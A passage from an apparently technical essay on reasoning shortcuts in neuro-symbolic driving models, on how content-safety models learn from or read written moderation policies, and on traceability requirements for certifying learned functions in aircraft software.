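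The training data usually pair each image with the correct action but not with the correct concepts, because having people label every concept in every image is expensive. Training therefore adjusts the concept units only through their effect on the action. Suppose the image in the example shows a pedestrian and no red light, so the network has the concepts the wrong way round. Stopping is still the correct action, so training pushes its probability from 0.92 toward 1. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of stopping eight times as much as the same increase in the pedestrian probability (0.8 against 0.1), so training on this image mostly strengthens the mistake.

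Marconato, Vergari and colleagues call the result a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). The network fits the training actions as well as any network could, but its concepts don't match what is in the images. Training on more images of the same kind won't remove the shortcut, because the network already predicts the right actions for them.

### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

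Marconato and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of shortcuts. They treat the network as a mapping from what is in the scene to what the concept units output. With two concepts there are four possible scenes, and the table shows three of the mappings that always produce the correct action.

| Scene | Correct action | Intended report | Names swapped | One unit does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
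| Empty road | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

For the empty road, the network has to report "neither", since any other report would stop the car. For each of the other three scenes, it can report "pedestrian", "red light" or "both", because each of these reports stops the car. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that get every action right, only one of which is intended. This count assumes the training data include all four scenes, so the shortcuts don't come from a gap in the data. A network can also blend several mappings, for example by reporting "pedestrian" and "red light" with equal probability.

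Now suppose that each concept unit receives input only from its own object. On an empty road, both units must be off. When a pedestrian appears, the red-light unit's input doesn't change, so it stays off, and the pedestrian unit must switch on to stop the car. Likewise, when there is a red light but no pedestrian, only the red-light unit must switch on. These scenes determine both units' outputs in every case, so only the intended mapping remains.

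The argument holds only if the training data include a scene with a pedestrian and no red light. If every pedestrian in the data is crossing at a red light, the red-light unit is enough to stop the car, and the network might never learn to switch on the pedestrian unit.

Several of the checks described in earlier sections would miss a shortcut. All 27 mappings would have perfect conformance, because it is judged by the car's actions. If "pedestrian" were defined for a solver as the pedestrian unit being on, the solver would prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, whatever that unit detects. And if the car stopped for a pedestrian, an investigator might find a valid rule and the correct action in the log, but with a red light that wasn't there recorded as the reason.

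### Actions and concepts on real roads

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam frames that Yiran Xu and colleagues published in 2020. Each frame comes with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 yes/no concepts that could justify them. There are 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for tuning and 4,572 for testing.

Marconato and colleagues wrote the traffic rules as logic:

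- A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road allows the car to move forward.
- A red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle requires it to stop.
- Stopping rules out moving forward, and a clear road rules out an obstacle.
- The car may turn left if there is a left lane, a green light for the left turn or traffic to follow on the left, provided that nothing forbids the turn. A missing lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left forbids it. The rules for turning right are the same, with the sides reversed.

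For these rules, the counting formula gives a number with more than 900 digits. The formula assumes that every combination of concepts occurs and that the network can learn any mapping, so the number describes what the rules permit rather than what a network is likely to learn.

In the experiment, an existing object-detection network reduced each frame to 2,048 numbers. A smaller network turned those into the 21 concepts, and DeepProbLog applied the rules. Marconato and colleagues chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions obey the rules, given the concepts. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. A score is high only if the system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

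| System | Concept labels in training | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | No | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with a penalty for uneven use of concepts | No | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog | Yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with the same penalty | Yes | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained only on concept labels, with the rules added afterwards | Yes | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC, which learns its own weights instead of using the rules | Yes | 70.8 | 62.1 |

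A developer who looked only at the action scores would choose a system trained without concept labels, although both such systems score much lower on concepts than the others. Shortcuts don't cause all of their concept errors, because some concepts are hard to recognize. Even with labels for every concept in every training frame, concept scores stayed near 60. The 21-point difference between DeepProbLog with and without labels is therefore a better measure of the damage from shortcuts.

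The action score fell by about three points when the network also had to match the concept labels. One likely reason is that the rules don't perfectly describe how people labeled the actions. A network that doesn't have to match the concept labels can compensate for a poor rule by outputting whatever concepts produce the right action.

Marconato and colleagues also compared the true combination of concepts in each training frame with the combination the network predicted. Without concept labels, the network predicted the same combination for every frame that called for certain actions. With labels, its predictions were much closer to the truth, except for left turns. The labels for left turns were poor, with the concepts that would justify the turn marked as absent in many frames. Mistaking pedestrians for red lights is an example of an error the rules allow, but the comparison doesn't show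 how often the network made it, because it covers only whole combinations of concepts.

### When an ambulance may ignore red lights

A shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network's concepts with a different rule. Suppose a developer puts the trained network into an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 mappings that worked perfectly under the old rule, 15 would send the ambulance toward a pedestrian in at least one of the four scenes.

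Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a test of this kind. BDD-OIA consists of recorded frames and can't be used to generate new combinations of concepts, so they created SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same actions and concepts and, by default, the same rules. Its generator picks an action, then concepts that justify it, and renders a three-dimensional traffic scene showing those concepts. They trained five systems on 6,820 images with the normal rules and tested them on 1,000 images with the emergency rule. Scores can range from 0 to 1.

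| System | Concept score | Action score, normal rules | Action score, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The first two systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, apply expert rules, so a developer can replace the old rule with the new one. Unlike DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Both systems learned mediocre concepts and lost accuracy when the rule changed, as the theory predicts.

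I would not read the size of the drop as a measure of shortcuts, because the emergency images may have been harder and the experiment has no version of DeepProbLog with correct concepts to compare against. The plain network and the one using CLIP (a model trained on images with captions) predict actions directly, so they have no rule to replace. Yet the one using CLIP did best on the emergency images, which suggests that the old and new rules often agree there. The emergency rule also seems to contain a misprint, as it applies both the original and the alternative version when there is *no* emergency.

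### What the remedies leave

The counting formulas also show how much each remedy helps with the rule about pedestrians and red lights.

| Remedy | Mappings left out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Label the concepts in one of the three stopping scenes | 9 |
| Label them in two of the three | 3 |
| Label them in all three | 1 |
| Require a different report for each scene | 6 |
| Train on the emergency rule as well | 4 |
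| Let each unit see only its own object | 1 |

These counts apply to networks that fit the training data perfectly, which real training often doesn't achieve. Most of the experiments below also use tasks much simpler than driving.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but this took about 338,000 labels, 21 for each training frame. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut would require labels for every possible combination of concepts, and 21 concepts have about two million combinations.

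Labeling only a few concepts can fail in practice even when it should work in theory. In one of Marconato and colleagues' experiments, the network saw two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. The digits in each training pair were both even or both odd, and the pairs covered 16 of the 100 possible combinations. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have been enough to fix the meaning of all ten. But with only these labels, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.1 out of 100. Adding the penalty for uneven use of concepts raised it to 88.

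That penalty needs no labels and is easy to add. On BDD-OIA, it improved the concept score by nine points without hurting the action score. But it pushes the network toward using each concept's values equally often, which is wrong for a concept such as "pedestrian" if most frames don't contain one.

**Training on several tasks at once** rules out any mapping that fails on one of them. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right, but it gets the product of 0 and 2 wrong because it calculates 1 × 1. DeepProbLog's digit score was 0 when it learned from sums, 38 when it learned from products and 99.8 when it learned from both.

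For driving, someone would have to find extra tasks that separate the concepts and then label the correct actions for them. The emergency rule is a natural choice for such a task. In the four-scene example, the four mappings that fit this rule as well are always correct about pedestrians. They can be wrong about a red light only when a pedestrian is also present, an error that affects neither rule.

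With **separate units**, the same small network reads each digit on its own. When the training data covered every pair of digits, none of the well-trained networks with separate units learned a shortcut, compared with 83% to 100% of those without, depending on the system. Separation was not enough when the training data had only the 16 even or odd pairs, and one system scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

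Unlike a row of handwritten digits, a dashcam frame is not already divided into separate objects. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that a developer needs either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. To show the pedestrian unit only pedestrians, something must already have found them, so for this concept separation partly assumes that the problem has been solved.

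The usual way to make a network report different concepts for different scenes is to train a second network to reconstruct the image from those concepts. This prevents the first network from using one unit for everything, but it doesn't prevent concepts from swapping names. The survey considers this method impractical for complex images such as dashcam frames.

**Adding a rule** can take less work than any of these. The survey suggests stating that a light can't be red and green at once. If the data include pedestrians in front of green lights, and the network recognizes the green light, it can no longer classify the pedestrian as a red light. But an expert first has to notice the ambiguity and know a fact that removes it.

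The survey compares ten remedies for shortcuts. Four of them, including concept labels, have been tested on BDD-OIA, and none of the four eliminated all the shortcuts. The survey lists no tests of the other six on that data set.

### Making the network unsure of the right things

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to reveal which concepts those shortcuts affect. Ordinary systems often assign high confidence to concepts they have learned incorrectly, so a user can't tell when, for example, "green light" is reliable but "red light" is not.

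BEARS trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts while still getting the actions right. One network might label every pedestrian and red light as "red light", while another labels them all as "pedestrian". For either one, averaging the networks' answers gives 50% for "pedestrian" and 50% for "red light". If the rules and data allow only one meaning for "green light", the networks agree on it and the average is close to 100% when there is one, so the user knows which concept to trust.

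A single network that gives each concept its own independent probability can't do this safely. If it assigned 50% to "pedestrian" and 50% to "red light", the chance that neither was present would be 25%, so under the rules there would be a 25% chance that the car may go. BEARS avoids the problem by averaging complete answers. Each of its networks assigns 100% probability to there being something to stop for, so the average is also 100%.

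BEARS made three kinds of neuro-symbolic system better at identifying their unreliable concepts on four data sets, including BDD-OIA, and it outperformed other methods of estimating uncertainty. It needs no concept labels but requires training several networks, though 5 to 10 are enough in practice, according to the survey. A newer method, NeSyDM (van Krieken et al., 2026), trains a single network that can represent links between concepts. According to the survey, its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those of BEARS.

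Neither method corrects the concepts, but a developer can use the uncertainty to decide which ones to pay people to label. In the BEARS experiments, labels chosen this way helped more than labels chosen by the uncertainty of an ordinary system. However, agreement among the networks is only weak evidence that they learned the intended concept, because they might all have learned the same wrong one, especially if it is easier to detect.

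### Starting from a model that already knows the words

A *vision-language model* learns from huge numbers of images with text, so it has linked the word "pedestrian" to pictures of pedestrians before anyone gives it a traffic rule. According to the 2026 survey, this should have some of the same effect as concept labels and multiple tasks. A developer could use such a model to label the concepts in the training images, or to supply the concepts directly.

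Their review of the evidence is more cautious. It cites 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues in which these models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. It also describes a failure more closely related to reasoning shortcuts. Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to name the concepts in a problem and write a program that used them. The models sometimes reached the right answer with concepts that didn't match the input.

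The CLIP result on SDD-OIA is hard to interpret. The network using CLIP chose actions well under both rules, yet its concept score was the lowest of the five. Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer its concepts from patterns inside the network, and they warn that this method adds noise. CLIP may therefore have represented the concepts better than the score suggests.

Newer models probably recognize pedestrians and traffic lights much more reliably than the models in the 2025 studies, which removes one source of error. But if a developer trains such a model further on actions alone, the rules still permit all 27 mappings, so the developer would need to test the concepts again afterward, even if the model had named them correctly before.

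### Testing the words as well as the rules

An auditor learns most from images that show only one of two concepts that usually appear together, such as a pedestrian in front of a green light or a red light above an empty crossing. The auditor should compare each concept unit's output with what a person sees in the image, instead of checking only whether the car stops.

This check takes far fewer labels than training. Suppose the auditor randomly selects 300 frames that show a pedestrian and no red light. If the pedestrian unit switches on in all of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1% of similar frames. The red-light unit should stay off in these frames. If it switches on, it may be responding to pedestrians too.

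A full table of true against reported concepts is safer than a single summary figure. Bortolotti and colleagues measure *concept collapse*, the share of possible concept combinations that the network never reports. In the four-scene example, a network that relies on one unit for everything reports only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps the two names reports all four, so its collapse is 0, even though it mislabels every lone pedestrian.

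Some checks don't require concept labels. The program countrss, by Bortolotti and colleagues, counts the shortcuts that a set of rules and training examples allows, so a developer can find an ambiguous rule before training a network. It works on all the tasks in their collection except BDD-OIA. An auditor can also train several networks and look for concepts that they predict differently, as BEARS does.

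The auditor doesn't have to resolve every confusion. If a car must stop for both a cyclist and a fallen branch, mixing them up may never matter. Marconato and colleagues recommend concentrating labels on the distinctions that a new task is likely to need, such as pedestrians and red lights. Somebody should record those distinctions next to the rules and retest them whenever a rule changes, because a confusion that was harmless under the old rule may be dangerous under the new one.

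## Content-safety models that learn from or read a written policy

The rules on what people may post online, or what a chatbot may help with, fill whole documents, whereas the traffic rules in a driving experiment fit into a few lines of logic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's.

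A *written policy* is a set of source rules in ordinary language. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms generally write policies for frontline reviewers as clear-cut rules that leave little to personal judgment, so that different reviewers reach the same decision. Developers can get a language model to apply such rules in two main ways. They can train it on examples that people or other models have labeled under the policy, or they can give it the policy text with each message it judges.

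### One post under three designs

Suppose clause 4 of a health forum's policy forbids members from suggesting that someone else change the dose of a prescribed drug. A member writes, "My doctor lowered my digoxin when my potassium dropped. Ask yours if you should take less too." Digoxin is a form of digitalis, and the advice is medically sensible. But the moderators decide that the post breaks clause 4 because it raises the idea of taking less.

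The oldest design is a classifier trained on labels. Moderators label thousands of posts under the policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, and has to infer the rules from patterns in the labeled examples. For the digoxin post, it might output a 70% probability of a violation, and the forum might remove any post above 50%. An auditor can point to that score, similar posts in the training data and, if someone kept a record, the version of the policy that the labelers used, but nothing in the classifier connects the score to clause 4.

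Now the forum amends clause 4 to allow posts that only tell a member to ask a doctor. The score for the digoxin post is still 70%, because the amendment changes neither the classifier's inputs nor its weights. To apply the amendment, the developer has to find the training posts that the exception covers, relabel them, retrain the classifier and test it again.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, brought the text of the rules into training. It shapes the chatbot's own answers, whereas the classifier is a separate filter. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

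1. Train a reasoning model, which writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers, to be helpful, without using any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions and collect its answers to prompts on that topic. The chains of thought now refer to the policy.
3. Filter out poor examples with a second model that has access to the policy, and delete the policy text from the instructions.
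4. Fine-tune the first model on what remains. The policy is missing from the instructions but present in the reasoning, so the model learns to recall it.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers against the policy.

Earlier methods used written rules only to produce training labels, without giving the model the rules themselves. OpenAI reported that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

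If a user asks such a chatbot to draft the digoxin post, its chain of thought might recall clause 4 and lead to a refusal. An auditor can compare the recalled wording with the real clause. After the amendment, though, the model still recalls the old clause until the developer generates new examples and retrains it.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with downloadable weights. Each model reads the policy and the post together, writes a chain of thought, and then gives its decision. For the digoxin post, it might quote clause 4, pick out the words "take less too" and report a violation. An auditor can point to the exact text the model received, the clause it cited and the reasoning it wrote before deciding. To apply the amendment, the forum edits the clause, and the next decision uses the new wording.

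OpenAI still used labels to train Safety Reasoner, its internal version of the tool, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labeling tasks. The model learned how to apply a policy this way, but it could also have learned a general sense of what experts forbid, which may conflict with a new policy.

### When the rule changes

Editing a clause takes minutes, but the edit is useful only if the model's decisions follow it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tests this with a model that checks AI agents' actions against an editable policy. The researchers edited rules, such as those on data retention and who may receive a message, without changing the model. They then tested 30 cases in which the edit changed the correct answer and 30 in which it didn't. The model was right under both versions of the rule in 21 of the 30 changed cases and in all 30 of the others. Testing only the unaffected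 cases would have missed the nine failures.

Changes to the list of categories caused more errors. Deleting a category cut accuracy on 24 actions from 96% to 50%, even though the policy named a fallback. Reversing the order of the categories cut it to 75%.

The forum's amendment is an exception, and exceptions are a known weak point for models. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply policies supplied with the request, scores dropped when rules had exceptions and conditions. Long policies were also harder to apply all at once than one rule at a time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% on whole policies and 52.4% when it checked rules individually, which requires a separate run for each rule. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 54.2% on whole policies, though models released since may well do better.

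*SingGuard* (2026) trains its model on examples in which the same content has different labels under different rules, so a model that ignores the policy can't label them all correctly.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs before and after a policy amendment. It used 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote that might stir up hostility between men and women. Moderators had sorted the posts into four risk levels, and new exceptions changed the correct level for 10,000 of them. In the table, *precision* is the share of posts assigned to a level that belonged there, and *recall* is the share of posts belonging to a level that were assigned to it, both averaged over the four levels.

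| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on labels | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Same base model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Library of labeled cases | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

Even with outdated training, the fine-tuned model outperformed the model that was given the current policy to read. The second model had no special training for moderation, however, so the gap is not a fair measure of how well gpt-oss-safeguard and its successors perform.

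The third system, CaseLaw, finds up to 16 stored posts that resemble the new one and classifies it by a vote of their labels. For the digoxin post, the forum would relabel the stored posts that the exception covers, with no retraining. An auditor can point to the precedents used in the vote, and these did determine the outcome, because no other model changes the result afterward. But the decision traces to precedents rather than to the clause itself, and another neural network determines which posts count as similar. The comparison also favors CaseLaw, which received the revised labels while the fine-tuned model apparently did not. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases received new labels, which would have been enough to retrain a classifier too.

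### Accuracy, speed and cost

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model had to apply several policies at once and get them all right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of inputs, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model that gpt-oss-safeguard started from. Because the scoring is strict, accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would mean the model was right about 93% of the time on each policy.

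On two public sets of labeled messages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, within about two points of the best system OpenAI tested. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Majumdar and colleagues tested general-purpose models on Bluesky posts, with the policy in the prompt. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own combination of software and human moderators. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts but found only 12% of the violations. Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so these scores are rough.

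In the same study, Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one set of rules had apparently made the model harder to steer with a different set.

Reading the policy can take little extra time or money. One open model handled 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy and 61 with only short definitions of the labels. Using the full policy with the commercial models cost between one and two cents a post.

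Written reasoning makes a model much slower. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a model that reasons before each verdict with a classifier that outputs only a probability, both trained on the same dataset. The reasoning model took about 10 seconds per verdict and the classifier 0.07 seconds. The classifier scored slightly higher at judging chatbots' answers (F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) and lower at judging users' requests (75.9 against 78.7).

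Companies therefore combine the designs. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes the messages they select to Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches. Several successors from 2026 offer both fast classification and slower reasoning in one model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a fast mode and a slower one that writes out how a custom policy applies and cites the violated categories. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of policies with each request and can write out its reasoning only for the ones it predicts will be hard.

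Saving computation in these ways leaves gaps in the trace. If a small classifier lets a message through, the record contains a score but no reference to a policy clause. An auditor could rerun the message later with reasoning turned on, but the explanation would come from a different computation than the one that made the decision.

### Whether the cited clause decided the case

Even when a model reasons about every message, it may correctly quote a clause that isn't the reason for its verdict, much as a driving network's "red light" unit can switch on for a pedestrian. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

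One way to test the reasoning is to generate it several times and compare the verdicts. Na had a reasoning model write five chains of thought for the same input, and two chains led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases. This is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect, since a model that reasoned well would also reach the same answer each time. Na's earlier *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) is more informative because it compared versions of the same base model with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy and used about 100 times as much computing. It overturned the model's initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs, so in most cases the written reasons justified a verdict that the model would have given anyway.

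*LPG* (2026) introduces a model that gives verdicts such as "unsafe, policy 4", so that an auditor can look up the cited clause. Deleting that clause from the policy tests more directly whether it decided the case. If it did, the verdict should usually change to "safe".

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) applied this test to LPG's model, using 182 cases that the model had labeled unsafe. Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5% of the verdicts to "safe". Replacing it with a rule that permitted the same behavior should have changed every verdict, but it changed only 13 (7.1%). Shuffling the rules left 92.5% of verdicts the same, so the model was not simply reacting at random to a different list. It also named the position of the violated rule correctly 91% to 95% of the time.

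A model like this could correctly cite clause 4 for the digoxin post, then keep removing the post after clause 4 is changed to allow it. Together, the two results suggest that the model matches a message to a rule on the same subject, but its verdict depends mostly on what it learned to treat as unsafe during training. These results come from one model designed to keep its reasoning short, so the rates may be quite different for gpt-oss-safeguard and other models.

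### Checking the clause against the case

A good reply to these experiments is that a human moderator may also decide by instinct and look up the clause afterwards, and the decision is still sound if the clause covers the case. Anyone with the policy and the post can check whether it does, regardless of how the decision was made.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, made this check on a large scale at Reddit. They gave a second model the post, the rules and a moderation model's proposed decision. The second model had to cite a rule, say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and then judge whether the proposed decision was defensible. In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, it judged 92.3% defensible, although the moderation model's F1 score for agreement with human moderators was only 45.7%. The rules supported leaving up about 80% of the posts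 whose violations the moderation model appeared to have missed.

In 18.3% of the sample, however, the rules could support either decision. In these cases, a valid citation shows that the rules allowed the decision but not why the model chose it over the opposite one. Clearer rules make such cases less common. For one large Reddit community, their share was 18.2% when the second model had only the rules' titles and 7.4% when it had the full text with examples and exceptions. A person may have to decide the remaining cases. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of a community's broader values.

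The checking is uncertain because, although a program can easily confirm that a cited clause exists, deciding whether the clause covers the case takes judgment. O'Herlihy and Català repeated the check 1,000 times on each of 100 contested decisions. For 44 of them, the second model called the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. People disagree too. When two of Majumdar's colleagues judged which of two models had cited better support for its decision, their agreement was only fair.

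Checking past decisions also can't show what the model will do after an amendment. LPG's model would pass such a check whenever the clause it cited did forbid the post, yet it kept nearly all its verdicts when the rule was reversed. To test for this before an amendment, the forum could keep, for each clause, a few posts that only that clause forbids, and rerun them once with the clause deleted and once with its meaning reversed. If the model still labels the digoxin post a violation of clause 4, it has cited the clause without following it.

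## Certifying learned functions in aircraft: what replaces the trace to requirements

Aircraft software can depart from its written requirements, just as a moderation model can cite the right clause without having followed it. Developers have long had to guard against this, so they link each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it before the software flies. Regulators now have to decide what developers can offer in place of those links when a function is learned through training.

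### From a requirement to the code and back

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain the trace it expects. An invented example, using the simplified collision-avoidance numbers from earlier, has four levels:

1. **System requirement.** The system shall warn the pilots of a possible collision.
2. **High-level requirement.** The software shall issue an advisory if two aircraft will pass within 25 seconds and less than 600 feet apart in height.
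3. **Low-level requirement.** Divide the distance by the closing speed to get the time. If the time is under 25 seconds and the predicted height difference is under 600 feet, switch the advisory on.
4. **Code.** A function performs these steps, and a comment above it gives the number of the requirement, such as REQ_123.

A low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it without any other information. Engineers usually add the trace links by hand, then check them in both directions.

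Tracing from requirements to functions exposes missing functions. Suppose another requirement forbids telling the pilots to descend when they are close to the ground. If no function cites it, somebody probably forgot to write one. Tracing from functions back to requirements exposes unwanted functions. If a function silences advisories during landing and cites no requirement, either the requirements are incomplete or the software does something nobody asked for. Tests written from the requirements could easily miss an unwanted function, because no requirement would prompt anyone to look for it.

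The comment doesn't prove that the function satisfies REQ_123. Aravantinos and Diehl describe traces as a practical substitute for a proper argument, useful because they at least make engineers think about why each piece of code is there. The trace also doesn't show which came first, since engineers may write the code before the requirements as long as the finished documents agree.

### Why a deep network has no low-level requirements

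To write low-level requirements for recognizing pedestrians in a camera image, an engineer would have to divide the task into steps precise enough to program. Computer vision researchers tried this for decades, and networks that found their own steps did better. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that if engineers could write such requirements, a programmer could implement them directly and nobody would need the network. The difficulty therefore comes from the task rather than from neural networks.

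Their argument therefore doesn't cover networks chosen for other reasons. The designers of the ACAS Xu networks wanted to save memory, and they already had a table with the right scores for every stored state. That table can largely serve as a low-level requirement. KBANN's source rules can too, at least until training begins. In both cases, someone still has to check the trained network but has something detailed to check it against.

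Tracing the ordinary code in a deep network achieves little because that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The same code could detect either pedestrians or runways, depending on the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl reject linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, because nobody can say what a single weight is for, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link.

They propose these substitutes instead:

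| Conventional software | Substitute for a network |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code that runs the network, plus the weights |
| Tests of the high-level requirements | Scores on validation and test data, which nobody expects to reach 100% |
| Tests of the low-level requirements | None |

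The *learning configuration* is everything besides the data and the architecture that affects training, including the random seed and the software version. Together, the three should determine the weights uniquely. They fit the definition of a low-level requirement, since a training program can produce the network from them without further information. But a programmer who reads a low-level requirement also knows what the code should do, and nobody can learn that about a network from its learning configuration.

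### Tracing the data and the engineers' choices

Two further proposals would restore part of the trace's function, the first by changing how training data is linked to requirements. If a requirement is to "recognize obstacles in urban context", every image in the data set comes from a city, so linking them all to that requirement does not justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a *domain coverage model*, which divides the requirement into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers link each image to one of these situations.

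If a listed situation has no images, something is missing, much as when a requirement is uncited. Drawing up the list can also reveal misunderstandings, such as confusion about whether a highway inside the city limits counts as urban. A situation that covers thousands of images is probably too broad to be useful, and one that covers almost none is too narrow. Aravantinos and Diehl do not set exact limits.

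Their second proposal is to record how the engineers arrived at the network. Engineers work by trial and error, and often the only justification for a design is that it worked better than the last one. Each version would therefore carry a link to its predecessor, both versions' scores and the reason for the change. The score should reflect the network's function. For example, it might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse.

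This is a much weaker justification than a requirement. A new version could detect more pedestrians overall but fewer at night, and still be recorded as an improvement. A developer could also submit only the final version and claim it was the first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring developers to start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time, but concede that this may be too restrictive, because some designs work only once they have several layers.

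They published the paper with its reviews from a 2019 computer safety conference that had rejected it. One reviewer called the link between versions an excellent combination of design and testing traceability, but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. That objection seems right, because the trace ends at the data rather than at the code that will run, as it does in conventional software, and only the test scores connect the data to the network's behavior.

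### Extracting rules from a network that learned in flight

An earlier project tried to connect a network to its requirements through recovered rules. In the early 2000s, NASA, Boeing and several partners tested a flight control system on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The system used neural networks to estimate *stability and control derivatives*, numbers that describe how strongly an aircraft responds to changes such as a movement of a control surface. Engineers trained one network in advance and fixed its weights. A second part continued to learn in flight so it could adapt if, for example, the mechanism that moves a control surface failed.

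In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias investigated whether recovered rules could help verify this second part. They used a type of network that can add units as it learns. Each unit stores a reference point, a typical combination of input values. The network assigns each new input to the unit with the nearest reference point, and the inputs assigned to a unit form its *cell*.

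When an input v arrives, the nearest unit moves its reference point w towards it:

change in w = ε(v − w)

Here ε is a small fraction. If ε is 0.1 and the reference point has a speed of Mach 0.70, an input at Mach 0.80 moves it to 0.71. Neighboring units move as well. The borders between cells therefore shift during flight, so a set of rules describes the network only as it was when the rules were extracted.

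The extraction method produces one rule per cell. It collects the training inputs that went to a unit, finds the lowest and highest value of each variable among them, and joins these intervals with "and". One of the rules for pitching (the nose moving up or down) applies when:

- speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774;
- altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet;
- angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is between 2.15 and 2.46 degrees;
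- sideslip, the sideways angle of the airflow, is between −0.079 and 0.004 degrees.

It then gives an interval for each of four outputs. The first output, which relates the pitching force to the angle of attack, lies between 0.346 and 0.409.

Darrah and colleagues measured fidelity only on a simpler problem, a standard dataset of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They trained the network on 120 flowers, tested it on the other 30, and repeated this until every flower had been tested. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers. That is low for a small problem with only four inputs, and the way the method draws its rules partly explains it.

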